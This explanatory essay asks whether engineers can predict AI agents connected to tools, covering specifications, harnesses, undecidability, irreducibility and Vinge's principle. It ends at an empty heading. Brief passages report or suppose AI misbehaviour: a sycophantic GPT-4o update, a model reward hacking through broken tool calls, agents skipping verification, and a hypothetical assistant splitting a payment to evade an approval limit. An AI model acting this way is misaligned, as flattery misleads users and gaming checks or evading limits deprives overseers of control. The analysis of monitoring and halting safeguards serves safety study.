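# Whether engineers can predict everything a learning system will do once it is connected to other software

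## What predicting a learning system would involve

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The best-known kind today is the large language model. Developers train it on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. By itself, such a model only takes in and produces text, but companies now connect models to other software so that they can search the web, edit a file, send an email or pay a bill. Engineers would like to know before release what such a system will do. How much they can know depends on how the system works and on what they mean by "predict", since people use the word for several different things.

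### Software without a full specification

Engineers normally check a program's behavior against a specification, which states the correct output for each input. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a program that computes taxes. A tax return is either right or wrong, and a program that got 98% of them right would be considered faulty. The paper contrasts this with a system that writes captions for photographs. No rule states what makes a caption correct, and people rating the captions may disagree. Developers use machine learning for this task because they lack such a rule. They have examples of good captions, and training finds patterns that imitate them. Developers expect a few bad captions, so they don't treat one as a bug in the usual sense and instead measure what share of a sample is good enough.

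For predicting what a learning system will do, it is more useful to regard the training data as an inadequate substitute for a specification than as the specification itself. The data fix the right answers only for the examples they contain, and engineers worry about all the other cases. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that a training set is not an adequate substitute for cars that must recognise pedestrians, even though it is hard to specify what counts as recognising one. *A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) comes close to treating the data as the specification, describing a learned model as a specification based on its data.

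Kästner and colleagues concede that most ordinary software, unlike the tax program, has only an informal or partial specification, or none in writing, though engineers could in principle write one on demand and use it to settle who is at fault. AI companies describe how their models should behave in long documents known as model specs or constitutions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested such documents with over 300,000 generated requests, each of which put two reasonable values in conflict, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Twelve models answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Three of the twelve then judged whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's own published document, and any two of these judges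 agreed only about 70% of the time. The researchers built the requests to be hard, so the figures do not describe everyday use, but they do show that a plain-language specification leaves a good deal open to interpretation, even for a reader who has the whole text.

### One turn of an agent's work

A small firm might connect a language model to its email, its calendar and a payment service so that it can work as an office assistant. The assistant would be an AI agent, a learned model run in a loop where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps would work for the office assistant.

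An employee asks the assistant to pay the printer's invoice and arrange a call with the printer next week. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, puts this message into a longer text called the prompt, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a note of what the assistant may do without asking. The model then produces text that is either a message for the employee or a tool call, which is a request to another program. The first tool call might be a search for the word "invoice" in the email program. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the end of the prompt. The model runs again on the longer prompt and produces the next request, perhaps a payment. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the accumulated text grows too long, the Codex harness replaces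 it with a shorter version and continues.

After the first step, much of the model's input is text that its developers never saw. The input to the payment request includes the printer's email and anything else the search returned.

The harness also shapes behaviour. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide it into eight components, including memory, tools, permissions and the sandbox (the barrier that limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach). They cite a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The test did not equalise the computing power the two harnesses used, so the gap is a rough measure of the harness's effect. Still, engineers who could predict the model's behaviour would also have to account for the harness to predict the assistant's, and the assistant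 can change while the model stays the same. Bolin notes that an outside server supplying tools to Codex can change the list of tools it offers in the middle of a conversation.

### Learning before and after release

During training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given prompt. After release, the weights usually stay the same. According to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), this is because updating them requires training equipment, may damage the model's existing abilities, and calls for another round of evaluation and safety testing.

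A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. If the employee mentions that the printer has changed banks, the new account number stays in the prompt for the rest of the conversation and can alter every later step. A harness can also save notes from one conversation and supply them in the next. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, measured the effect by giving a small model streams of related tasks and placing records of its earlier attempts in the prompt. With the best method of choosing records, average success rose from 28.8% to 49.4% without any change to the weights. The agent also looked things up less and often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task. An engineer who had tested the assistant only on its first day would have missed both the higher success rate and the skipped checks.

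Developers also replace the weights later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had not intended this and began to withdraw the update three days later. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since launch, all under the same product name.

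The coding-tool company Cursor has retrained a model on its users' interactions and released a new version as often as every five hours, so a forecast about one version may be out of date within hours. Retraining of this kind can also teach a model reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the model learned to issue broken tool calls because they avoided negative rewards.

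### Five meanings of "predict"

An engineer at the firm could claim to predict the office assistant in any of these senses:

| Sense | What the engineer states beforehand | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | The exact step the system will take in a given situation | "It will search the mailbox for 'printer' and open the second result." |
| Outcome prediction | The result the system will reach, without the steps | "The printer will have the right sum by Friday." |
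| Rate forecast | How often a named behaviour will occur in a stated pattern of use | "Of the next 10,000 invoices from our present suppliers, it will pay about 20 to the wrong account." |
| Coverage | That every kind of behaviour that will occur is on the list of those considered | "Whatever it does this year, we will have thought of that kind of thing." |
| Guarantee | A proof that a named behaviour never occurs, under stated assumptions | "It cannot pay out more than 500 euros without a person's approval, provided the payment service enforces the limit and is its only route to the money." |

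Success at one of these predictions helps less with the others than one might expect. The engineer can be sure that the printer will be paid and still not know whether the assistant will check the mailbox or the calendar first. A good forecast of the error rate does not identify which 20 invoices will go wrong, and it no longer applies if the firm takes on suppliers whose invoices look different.

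Suppose the engineer has measured the rate of every fault on a long list, and the assistant then gets a 900-euro invoice past the approval rule by paying it in two halves. Every rate may have been accurate, but the list left out split payments because nobody had thought of them. The guarantee also held if it covered only single payments. Testing the email, calendar and payment tools one at a time would not have fixed this, since tools that work correctly on their own can still fail in combination.

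An engineer who knows almost nothing about the model can guarantee the 500-euro limit, because the payment service's code enforces it. The list of considered behaviours may also include obeying an instruction hidden in a stranger's email, even when nobody can say whether that will happen once a day or once in ten years.

### Forecasting where a system will work

Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026) that the field should aim at one of these targets in particular. They define predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a system's "validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as whether it did the task correctly or safely. Their opening example is a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel. They want to know whether anyone could have foreseen the failure before the robot set out, which is different from explaining it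 afterwards.

Engineers cannot tell from a system's average success rate alone when it will fail. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars that each complete 62.5% of their journeys. One fails on winding roads, another in fog, and two others fail in no pattern related to either condition. A passenger can use the first car safely by staying off mountain roads. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which one can expect a system to work its validity envelope. A system can be predictable in this sense and still work badly, as when a program always sends a customer's complaint to the wrong department.

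One measure of a system's predictability is how well the best available forecaster would do. For a yes-or-no outcome, let *f* be the forecast probability of success, and let *o* be 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. The error on one case is (*f* − *o*)², known as the Brier score. The system's unpredictability is the lowest average error that any forecaster in a chosen class can reach. It depends on the class because a forecaster with more data or computing power may find a pattern that a simple formula misses.

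Even the best forecaster makes some error. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who knows this and forecasts 0.7 on every toss still has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. This error comes from randomness (researchers call it aleatoric uncertainty), and studying past tosses won't reduce it. Error can also come from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), which more information or a better method can reduce. Predictions about the office assistant are subject to both. Many models choose each piece of output partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to different tool calls on different runs. But if the assistant regularly pays the wrong account when an invoice lists two, and nobody has noticed, the prediction error comes from ignorance, and a week of well-chosen tests would remove it.

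Zhou and colleagues conclude that forecasting everything a system does is usually the wrong aim. It is easier to forecast a less detailed outcome, such as whether a self-driving car will arrive safely, than the car's exact movements, which depend on other drivers and pedestrians. In one case they report, a small forecasting program estimated the chance that an older language model, GPT-3, would succeed at tidying a given piece of data, before the model ran. Refusing the cases with an estimated chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

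Outcome prediction estimates, case by case, whether a system will produce a particular result. It suits anyone deciding whether to give a particular job to a machine, but someone has to choose the outcome first. A forecaster trained to predict whether an assistant will pay the right sum can't predict whether it will also forward the invoice to a competitor, unless someone thought to include that outcome.

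### What the full range of behaviours asks for

Knowing the full range of a system's behaviours requires coverage, or guarantees broad enough to substitute for it. These are the two hardest of the five. An engineer can check an outcome prediction by waiting until Friday, and a rate forecast by sampling a few thousand invoices. Coverage is harder to check because it means that no behaviour is missing from a list. Even a year without an unlisted behaviour is only weak evidence that the list is complete, since a single one would show that it isn't.

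The list's usefulness also depends on how specific its entries are. "It will read mail, send mail, change the calendar or make a payment" may be a complete list of what the assistant can do through its tools, and the engineer can copy it straight from the harness. But it is nearly useless, because paying the printer and paying a fraudster fall under the same entry. It is much harder to claim that a list is complete when its entries are specific enough to be useful.

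A guarantee has to hold for every input that its assumptions allow, including emails that nobody has written yet. It also needs an exact statement of what it rules out. "No single payment above 500 euros" is easy to state exactly, but "no payment of a fraudulent invoice" is hard because nobody can list the features that would let a program distinguish every fraudulent invoice from an honest one. Even some precisely stated questions about programs are undecidable, which means that no single procedure can answer them correctly for every program.

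## Whether the mathematics of computation rules prediction out

Mathematicians have proved that certain kinds of prediction are impossible, but these proofs do not show that engineers cannot predict a particular system. Some people cite them to argue that nobody will ever fully predict what AI systems do, however good the tools become. One version of the argument rests on undecidability. Another rests on computational irreducibility, a property of processes whose results nobody can work out much faster than by running them.

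### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it eventually stops rather than running forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in finite time, whether that program halts on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

His proof works by contradiction. Suppose someone had written the procedure, H. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops at once. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. An author can make the catalogue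 wrong by looking up her own book and doing the opposite.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem applies to "Does it ever output the letter X?" but not to "Is it under 100 lines long?", which concerns the program's text. Rice's own version covers only the results that programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates it for actions, since a program can do something harmful without ever returning a result.

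### A program that pays only if another program halts

Suppose a firm owns a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly whether it will ever send money to a forbidden account. An engineer has a program M and wants to know whether M halts on some input. She writes a new program, Q, with two steps:

1. Run M on the input inside a simulation, so that nothing M does reaches the payment service.
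2. If M halts, send one euro to the forbidden account.

Q gets to the second step and pays if M halts, but never pays if M runs forever. The engineer could therefore learn whether M halts from the checker's verdict on Q. She can build a Q mechanically for any M, so the firm's checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026) uses the same construction in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, crediting it to Alfonseca and colleagues, and asks which rules finite evidence can settle. Anyone who runs Q long enough to see the payment has proof of a violation, but a million steps without a payment don't prove that the next step won't bring one. For other rules, finite evidence can't establish even a violation.

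| Rule for a program | Can finite evidence confirm every violation? | Can finite evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never make a forbidden payment | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on a fixed number of steps and customers | Yes | Yes |

With the secret, two reports that agree so far may differ later, and an observer can't tell whether a report has ended or is just slow.

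### From programs to AI systems

The argument about AI adds two premises to Rice's theorem: an AI system is a program, and "always behaves acceptably" is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every possible AI system, whether it always behaves acceptably. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) cites the theorem to support the view that intelligent systems are unpredictable.

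Melo and colleagues make the argument precise by assuming a perfect judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Writing such a judge may be the hardest part of the job, but they set that aside. They show that even with this judge, nobody can write a verifier that determines, for every AI system, from its code, whether the judge would return "true" for all of the system's outputs.

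Taken strictly, the premises are sound. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, but one can treat the random numbers as another input, as Amer and colleagues do. "Acceptable" needs an exact meaning, which the judge supplies. So the conclusion holds, and the remaining question is how much an engineer can learn from it about one office assistant.

### One program and all programs

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but an engineer has only one program to check, or a few versions of it. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, points out that the halting problem does not rule out many separate methods of prediction, each of them right about a broad class of programs. Amer and colleagues note that proving a particular operating-system kernel correct is consistent with their results. Melo and colleagues also emphasize that the limit applies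 to arbitrary systems. Engineers can build an unlimited number of systems guaranteed to have some property by starting with components proved to have it and joining them only in ways that preserve it.

Still, no one can predict what some individual programs will do. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The code is short and easy to read, but the program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not proved. They know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test.

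But the firm can refuse to run any program it can't clear, so it does not have to settle Goldbach's conjecture. The theorem applies to checkers that must give a correct yes or no every time, and a checker that may answer "don't know" avoids it, though the firm will then turn away some harmless programs.

How often such programs come up matters too. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random and found that about 1.6% of them performed the forbidden action, typically within the first six steps. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Random instructions are a poor model of the code an AI agent writes, so these figures don't measure how often hard cases occur in real use. They do suggest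 that hard cases mostly arise when somebody deliberately builds them. If so, a firm whose assistant takes instructions from strangers' emails should worry more than one whose assistant reads only the firm's own ledger.

Undecidability also does not set a minimum average error rate, as Amer and colleagues prove. For any pattern of use, some finite set of outputs covers, say, 99.9% of it. A filter that passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. The proof shows only that such a filter exists. Someone still has to work out which outputs in the set are permitted, and no single algorithm can do that for every set. Even so, the theorem does not rule out forecasts of error rates.

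It also counts against the stronger claim in *The Alignment Trap* (2025) that, under general conditions, impossibility results for perfect safety still apply when people tolerate a small error. If "error" means the share of actual uses that go wrong, this claim fails for the undecidability argument, as the filter shows. Amer and colleagues caution that a low average is a poor guide to the losses when an attacker chooses the inputs.

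Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list Rice's theorem among more than forty results and conjectures that they consider relevant to AI. They sort these by the kind of obstacle involved, which may be a limit on deduction (as in the halting problem), on generalising from limited experience, on telling apart systems that look the same from outside, on satisfying several aims at once, or on time and memory. They also mark how well each is established. The halting problem and Rice's theorem have full proofs. The unpredictability of superhuman AI, a separate argument about systems more capable than their observers, is marked as lacking rigour, and they question what "superhuman" means. They conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is a much narrower claim than ruling out prediction.

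### Finite machines

Turing's proof assumes unlimited time and memory, which real computers lack. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, and its operators limit how much text it can take in and put out. Melo and colleagues observe that there are 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits, so an engineer could in principle run the model on each one and apply the judge to the result. They call the question "decidable, though intractable".

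Engineers can't test a language model on every possible prompt because there are far too many. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, different prompts of 1,000 tokens. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An agent that has read a few emails is often working from a prompt much longer than 1,000 tokens.

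A similar argument covers programs that run for a long time. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* different states. If it runs for 2^*m* steps without outside input and hasn't yet made the forbidden payment, it must have repeated a state. It will then go round the same cycle forever and never pay. An engineer can therefore settle the question by waiting, but with even 1,000 bits of memory the wait would be about 10³⁰¹ steps.

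Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can read the code of every program and always predict correctly what it will do in much less time than the program takes to run. Suppose that a checker always decides correctly, in far fewer than *T* steps, whether a program with a time limit of *T* steps will make a payment within that limit. A programmer can then write a program that runs this checker on its own code, makes a payment if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe", so the verdict is wrong either way. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly *T* steps on at least some programs, which is about as many as it takes to run them. Pérez-Acle also tried eight checkers, each against a program built to defeat it. One searched the code for the forbidden instruction, another ran the program for half its time limit, and a third tossed a coin. Only the checker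 that ran the program for the whole limit got the answer right.

This proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about how hard computation is, but some related claims do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that if P is different from PSPACE, checking even one fixed, finite system can be infeasible. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class it can solve when the same limit applies to memory instead of time. Most computer scientists expect the two to differ, but nobody has proved it.

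Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this assumption that some checks have no "sub-exponential" procedure, but the assumption doesn't support a claim that strong. If P differs from PSPACE, the hardest checks have no polynomial-time procedure, but they could still have one whose running time grows faster than any polynomial and slower than an exponential. Researchers often based stronger claims of this sort on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of that hypothesis, found by its AI and accompanied by a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Arguments that rest on the hypothesis therefore no longer stand. Whether P equals NP, the best-known question of this kind, remains open.

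### Joining a model to other programs

The reply from finiteness depends on limits that someone must impose, and connecting a model to other software can remove them. Melo and colleagues describe how this happens. The operator of a language model cuts off each answer after a set number of tokens, so every answer ends. But an agent's harness calls the model in a loop, and if nothing limits the loop, the agent may never stop. A judge that approves answers one at a time also hasn't assessed their combined effect.

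*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) makes a similar point about a model joined to a program that checks its output. The combination can have undecidable behavior even when the model alone is too weak to, because the other program may supply the missing computational power. An office assistant that can write and run a script could run Q, or the search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture.

Amer and colleagues point out that even if a system has unlimited outside memory, applying the theorem to it requires showing that it can produce the outputs the proof needs. An assistant that can only search a mailbox and pay invoices may have no way to build and run Q, however many emails it can store.

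Pérez-Acle says his results apply if three conditions hold. The agent must submit code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The rule must concern what the code does, not how it reads, and every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check. A coding agent that can run any script with no time limit meets the first condition. If the firm adds a ten-minute limit, the problem is no longer undecidable, and the remaining difficulty is the amount of computation that checking requires.

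### All finite configurations at once

Gumbau Mezquita thinks that finiteness does less to avoid the mathematical limits on prediction than Melo and colleagues suppose. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about sentences of formal logic and the finite structures they describe. A finite structure is a limited collection of objects with relations among them, and it can encode every step of a computer's run. Trakhtenbrot showed that no procedure can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

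The proof resembles the one with Q. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, ending in a halt. If M halts, some finite structure fits the sentence. If M runs forever, none does, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures. A procedure that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually list that negation for any M that runs forever. Together with running M to see whether it stops, this would solve the halting problem. For AI, this means that no procedure can certify every safety property that holds across all finite systems, although engineers can in principle check a single finite system by exhaustive search.

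Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters only for claims about configurations with no upper limit on size, and engineers rarely need to make one. A firm runs one configuration of its assistant, or perhaps a few hundred over several years. Even the set of all configurations that fit into a given amount of memory is finite, so the theorem does not cover it. Gumbau Mezquita believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a fully general system that keeps rewriting itself, would need a claim with no size limit, because nobody could list beforehand what it might turn into. Today's developers mostly replace a model's weights themselves, and they can test the new version before they release it.

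He also applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting. For a broad class of update rules, he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether an update will leave its safety status unchanged. He infers that even if we know that a system is safe now, we have no general way to decide whether it will be safe after its next change. This inference doesn't hold for every rule in the class. In the paper's example, "safe" means that a program gives an answer for every input, and the update removes its answers for every input but one. The updated program is never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right. The inference does hold for some other rules, such as one that lets an update replace the system with any program it has stored, because the stored program could be Q.

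Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorems don't settle what will happen to any particular system. He writes that whether a deployed system ever falls into the gap he describes is "an empirical question".

### Building systems that halt

Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should build systems that always halt instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. The simplest method is a counter in the harness that ends the run after a set number of steps. They also suggest a mechanism inside the model that, after enough steps, moves it into a final state that no input can make it leave. They want the limits to be small enough to be useful, with something like 2⁸⁰ steps instead of 2 to the power of a million, and about 32 final states, so that human specialists could examine each state.

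Another of their suggestions is to make carrying on unattractive. The system's score would be

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a penalty for the time used. The penalty keeps growing and eventually exceeds any possible reward, so a system that maximises *U* will stop. This is weaker than a counter. A counter ends the run whatever the model has learned, but a penalty ends it only if the trained model really does act to maximise its score. Whether a trained model pursues the goal its designers specified is the very thing that Melo and colleagues set out to verify.

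They say that guaranteed halting makes a system's alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. For example, the office assistant can pay a fraudster in three steps and then halt. If a system always halts, the harness can also run the judge on each output before releasing it and replace any rejected output with a harmless default. This safeguard removes the need to predict the output, but it works only as well as the judge, and nobody has written a judge that recognises every fraudulent invoice.

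### Rule 30 and computational irreducibility

The argument from irreducibility concerns how much work a prediction takes. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram developed the idea while studying cellular automata, which are grids of squares whose colours change according to a fixed rule. His favourite is Rule 30. It starts with a row of white squares with one black square in the middle. The colour of each square in the next row depends on the three nearest squares in the row above. The new square is black if exactly one of these conditions is true: the left square is black, or at least one of the other two is black. Three squares can be coloured black or white in eight ways, so there are 2⁸, or 256, such rules, which Wolfram numbered.

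Rule 30 can be stated in one sentence, but it produces a very irregular pattern. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a web page about the problem, describes regular stripes on the left side of the pattern and a centre column that passes standard tests of randomness. An astronomer can use a formula to find where an idealised planet will be after a million orbits without calculating each orbit. Nobody knows a comparable formula for the colour of Rule 30's centre square in the millionth row, so people find it by running the rule a million times.

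Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to finding its result. He conjectures that every process that doesn't settle down or repeat can carry out any computation, and he concludes that such processes are irreducible. Applied to AI, the argument is that powerful learning systems are among these processes, so engineers can find out what they do only by running them. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, draws on the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will be both irreducible and unpredictable.

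Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that Wolfram gives no formal proof that these processes lack shortcuts, and that mathematicians have shown only that a few cellular automata can perform every possible computation. Wolfram (2019) himself treated the matter as unsettled for Rule 30 in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, which offered money for solutions to three problems about the rule's centre column. One problem, as reported in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*, is whether computing the *n*th cell takes at least on the order of *n* steps.

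### Predicting an irreducible process approximately

Tabatabaei Ghomi agrees that irreducible processes exist. His main objection is that irreducibility does not make them unpredictable. He considers several precise definitions of irreducibility and finds that each rules out prediction only by an extreme standard. If "irreducible" refers to the halting problem, it rules out only a method that works in all cases. If it means that no algorithm's running time grows more slowly, the guarantee holds only as the number of steps goes to infinity, so another algorithm may finish first over a shorter run. If it means that the exact answer is intractable, an approximate answer may be easy to find, as it often is in planning delivery routes or seating wedding guests.

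Tabatabaei Ghomi's most direct evidence comes from work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata. They blurred the patterns by merging neighbouring squares into larger blocks, and found that the blurred pattern of an irreducible rule can follow a much simpler rule. Blurring can turn Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, into Rule 0. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that scientists count a forecast as successful when it is accurate enough for its purpose; a weather forecaster, for example, doesn't have to track every molecule.

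The example also shows that blurring can remove important detail. Rule 0 turns every square white, so its pattern is perfectly predictable but contains almost nothing of interest. An approximate forecast helps only if it keeps the detail that people care about. "The assistant will send some emails this week" is a safe prediction, but it leaves out whether one of those emails will contain the firm's bank password.

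Useful approximations exist for learning systems. One is the small program that forecast GPT-3's failures at tidying data without reproducing the model's output. Irreducibility is therefore much more of an obstacle to predicting a system's actions over a long run than to predicting outcomes or rates.

### Running a copy

Anyone who can run a process ahead of time can predict what it will do, even if the process is irreducible. This is possible with software, though not with the weather. Engineers can copy the office assistant with the same weights, harness and prompt, feed the copy the same random numbers, and see which tool call it produces before the real assistant acts. The two should agree, apart from small differences in how computer chips round numbers. This takes roughly twice the work, which may be well worth it when the assistant is about to make a large payment.

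The copy stops reliably predicting what the assistant will do once the assistant depends on something outside itself. If the engineers run the copy on Monday, its search returns Monday's mail. By Tuesday the printer may have sent a corrected invoice, and the time the assistant would have chosen for the call may be taken. The engineers can give the copy a simulated mailbox and a simulated bank, but they will learn only what the assistant would do if people sent the replies the engineers made up. Some of the real replies will also depend on what the assistant writes. The assistant's code and weights do not contain what the printer will write back on Tuesday, so a faster computer wouldn't help, and the problem is not a result of undecidability or irreducibility.

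## Predicting a system from its goals and abilities

People predict one another without simulating anyone's brain. They consider what a person wants, knows and can do, and expect her to act in a way that serves her goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance and applied it to animals and machines as well. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, finds it increasingly useful for AI agents. He notes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In this usage, a system has a goal or a belief if attributing one to it helps people predict its behaviour, whether or not it has experiences.

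The method doesn't require a copy of the system or access to its code. An employee uses the method when they expect the office assistant to get the printer paid by Friday, whatever searches and messages that takes.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. An amateur playing Deep Blue could not have predicted its next move, but she could have predicted that she would lose. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe a player is strong if that belief doesn't help anyone predict the player's moves. An amateur would guess the same move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, because either way she can only pick the best move she sees. Her belief that Kasparov is stronger changes only her prediction of who will win.

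A reader commenting on *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a repost of the essay, objected that coins show the same pattern even though they are not intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of many tosses will be heads.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, compares uncertainty about a skilled player's moves with uncertainty about random ones. Suppose an amateur chess player writes down odds for each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those odds. She has the same expectations about either program's next move, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. She would assume that a move she thought unlikely was a good one if Deep Blue made it, but a blunder if RandomBlue did.

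The odds on each coin toss are enough to forecast the total. Predicting that Deep Blue will win also requires knowing that it chooses moves for their effect on the result. Its programmers knew this because they had designed how it searched through possible future moves.

### Vinge's Principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it and told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story. Yudkowsky later stated the lesson as a rule for fiction: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors (Arbital, *Vinge's Law*).

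Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the idea to real agents, arguing that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess at least as well by making those moves herself. The principle doesn't cover noughts and crosses, because an ordinary player can learn the best reply to every move and so knows what a perfect opponent might do.

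People who approve a new agent are in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers. The firm's engineer has to decide whether to release the office assistant without knowing what emails it will receive or what tool calls it will make. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, studied this problem for systems that design their own successors. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how such a system could reason reliably about its future versions. In this research, a system approving a successor may refer to the successor's actions only in general terms, such as "every payment it makes will be under 500 euros", and not by listing the payments.

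### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy turns this idea into a proof by contradiction. He means to show that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even knowing its final goals. The argument has three premises:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions.
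3. A person who could make the same decisions would be as smart as the superintelligence.

If someone could predict the decisions, premises 2 and 3 would make her as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts premise 1.

Premise 2 seems safe for chess, since a player can make the moves she predicts. Premise 3, however, fails for anyone who predicts with a machine's help. A reader of Arbital's page pointed out that one could get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. This would take impossibly long by hand, but an engineer could run a copy of Deep Blue and play its moves without getting any better at chess. Arbital's version of the principle excludes such cases by specifying prediction "without machine aid". Yampolskiy's proof needs the same restriction, although engineers seldom work without machines.

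Premise 3 also fails when the predictions cover only familiar situations. A receptionist who has worked for a doctor for ten years may be able to predict every prescription for a sore throat without knowing any medicine. The premise is plausible only for someone who predicts correctly in every situation, including new ones. The proof therefore rules out only a perfect record of predictions. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. He suggests as a rough rule that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence, but offers no measurements to support it.

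Checking a decision can also take much less ability than finding it. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but most can confirm with a pencil that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Someone who can only check answers still can't predict what the system will do, because they would have to try one candidate after another. But engineers have less need to predict each action when they can check it first. For example, the harness can hold each payment until a simple program has compared the account number with the supplier's file.

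But some checks are as hard as the original task. Confirming that a chess move is the best available can take as much searching as finding it. Yampolskiy also quotes a description of agents that win by means people would not understand even if they saw them in advance. Human approval would give little protection against such agents.

### Whether the steps matter

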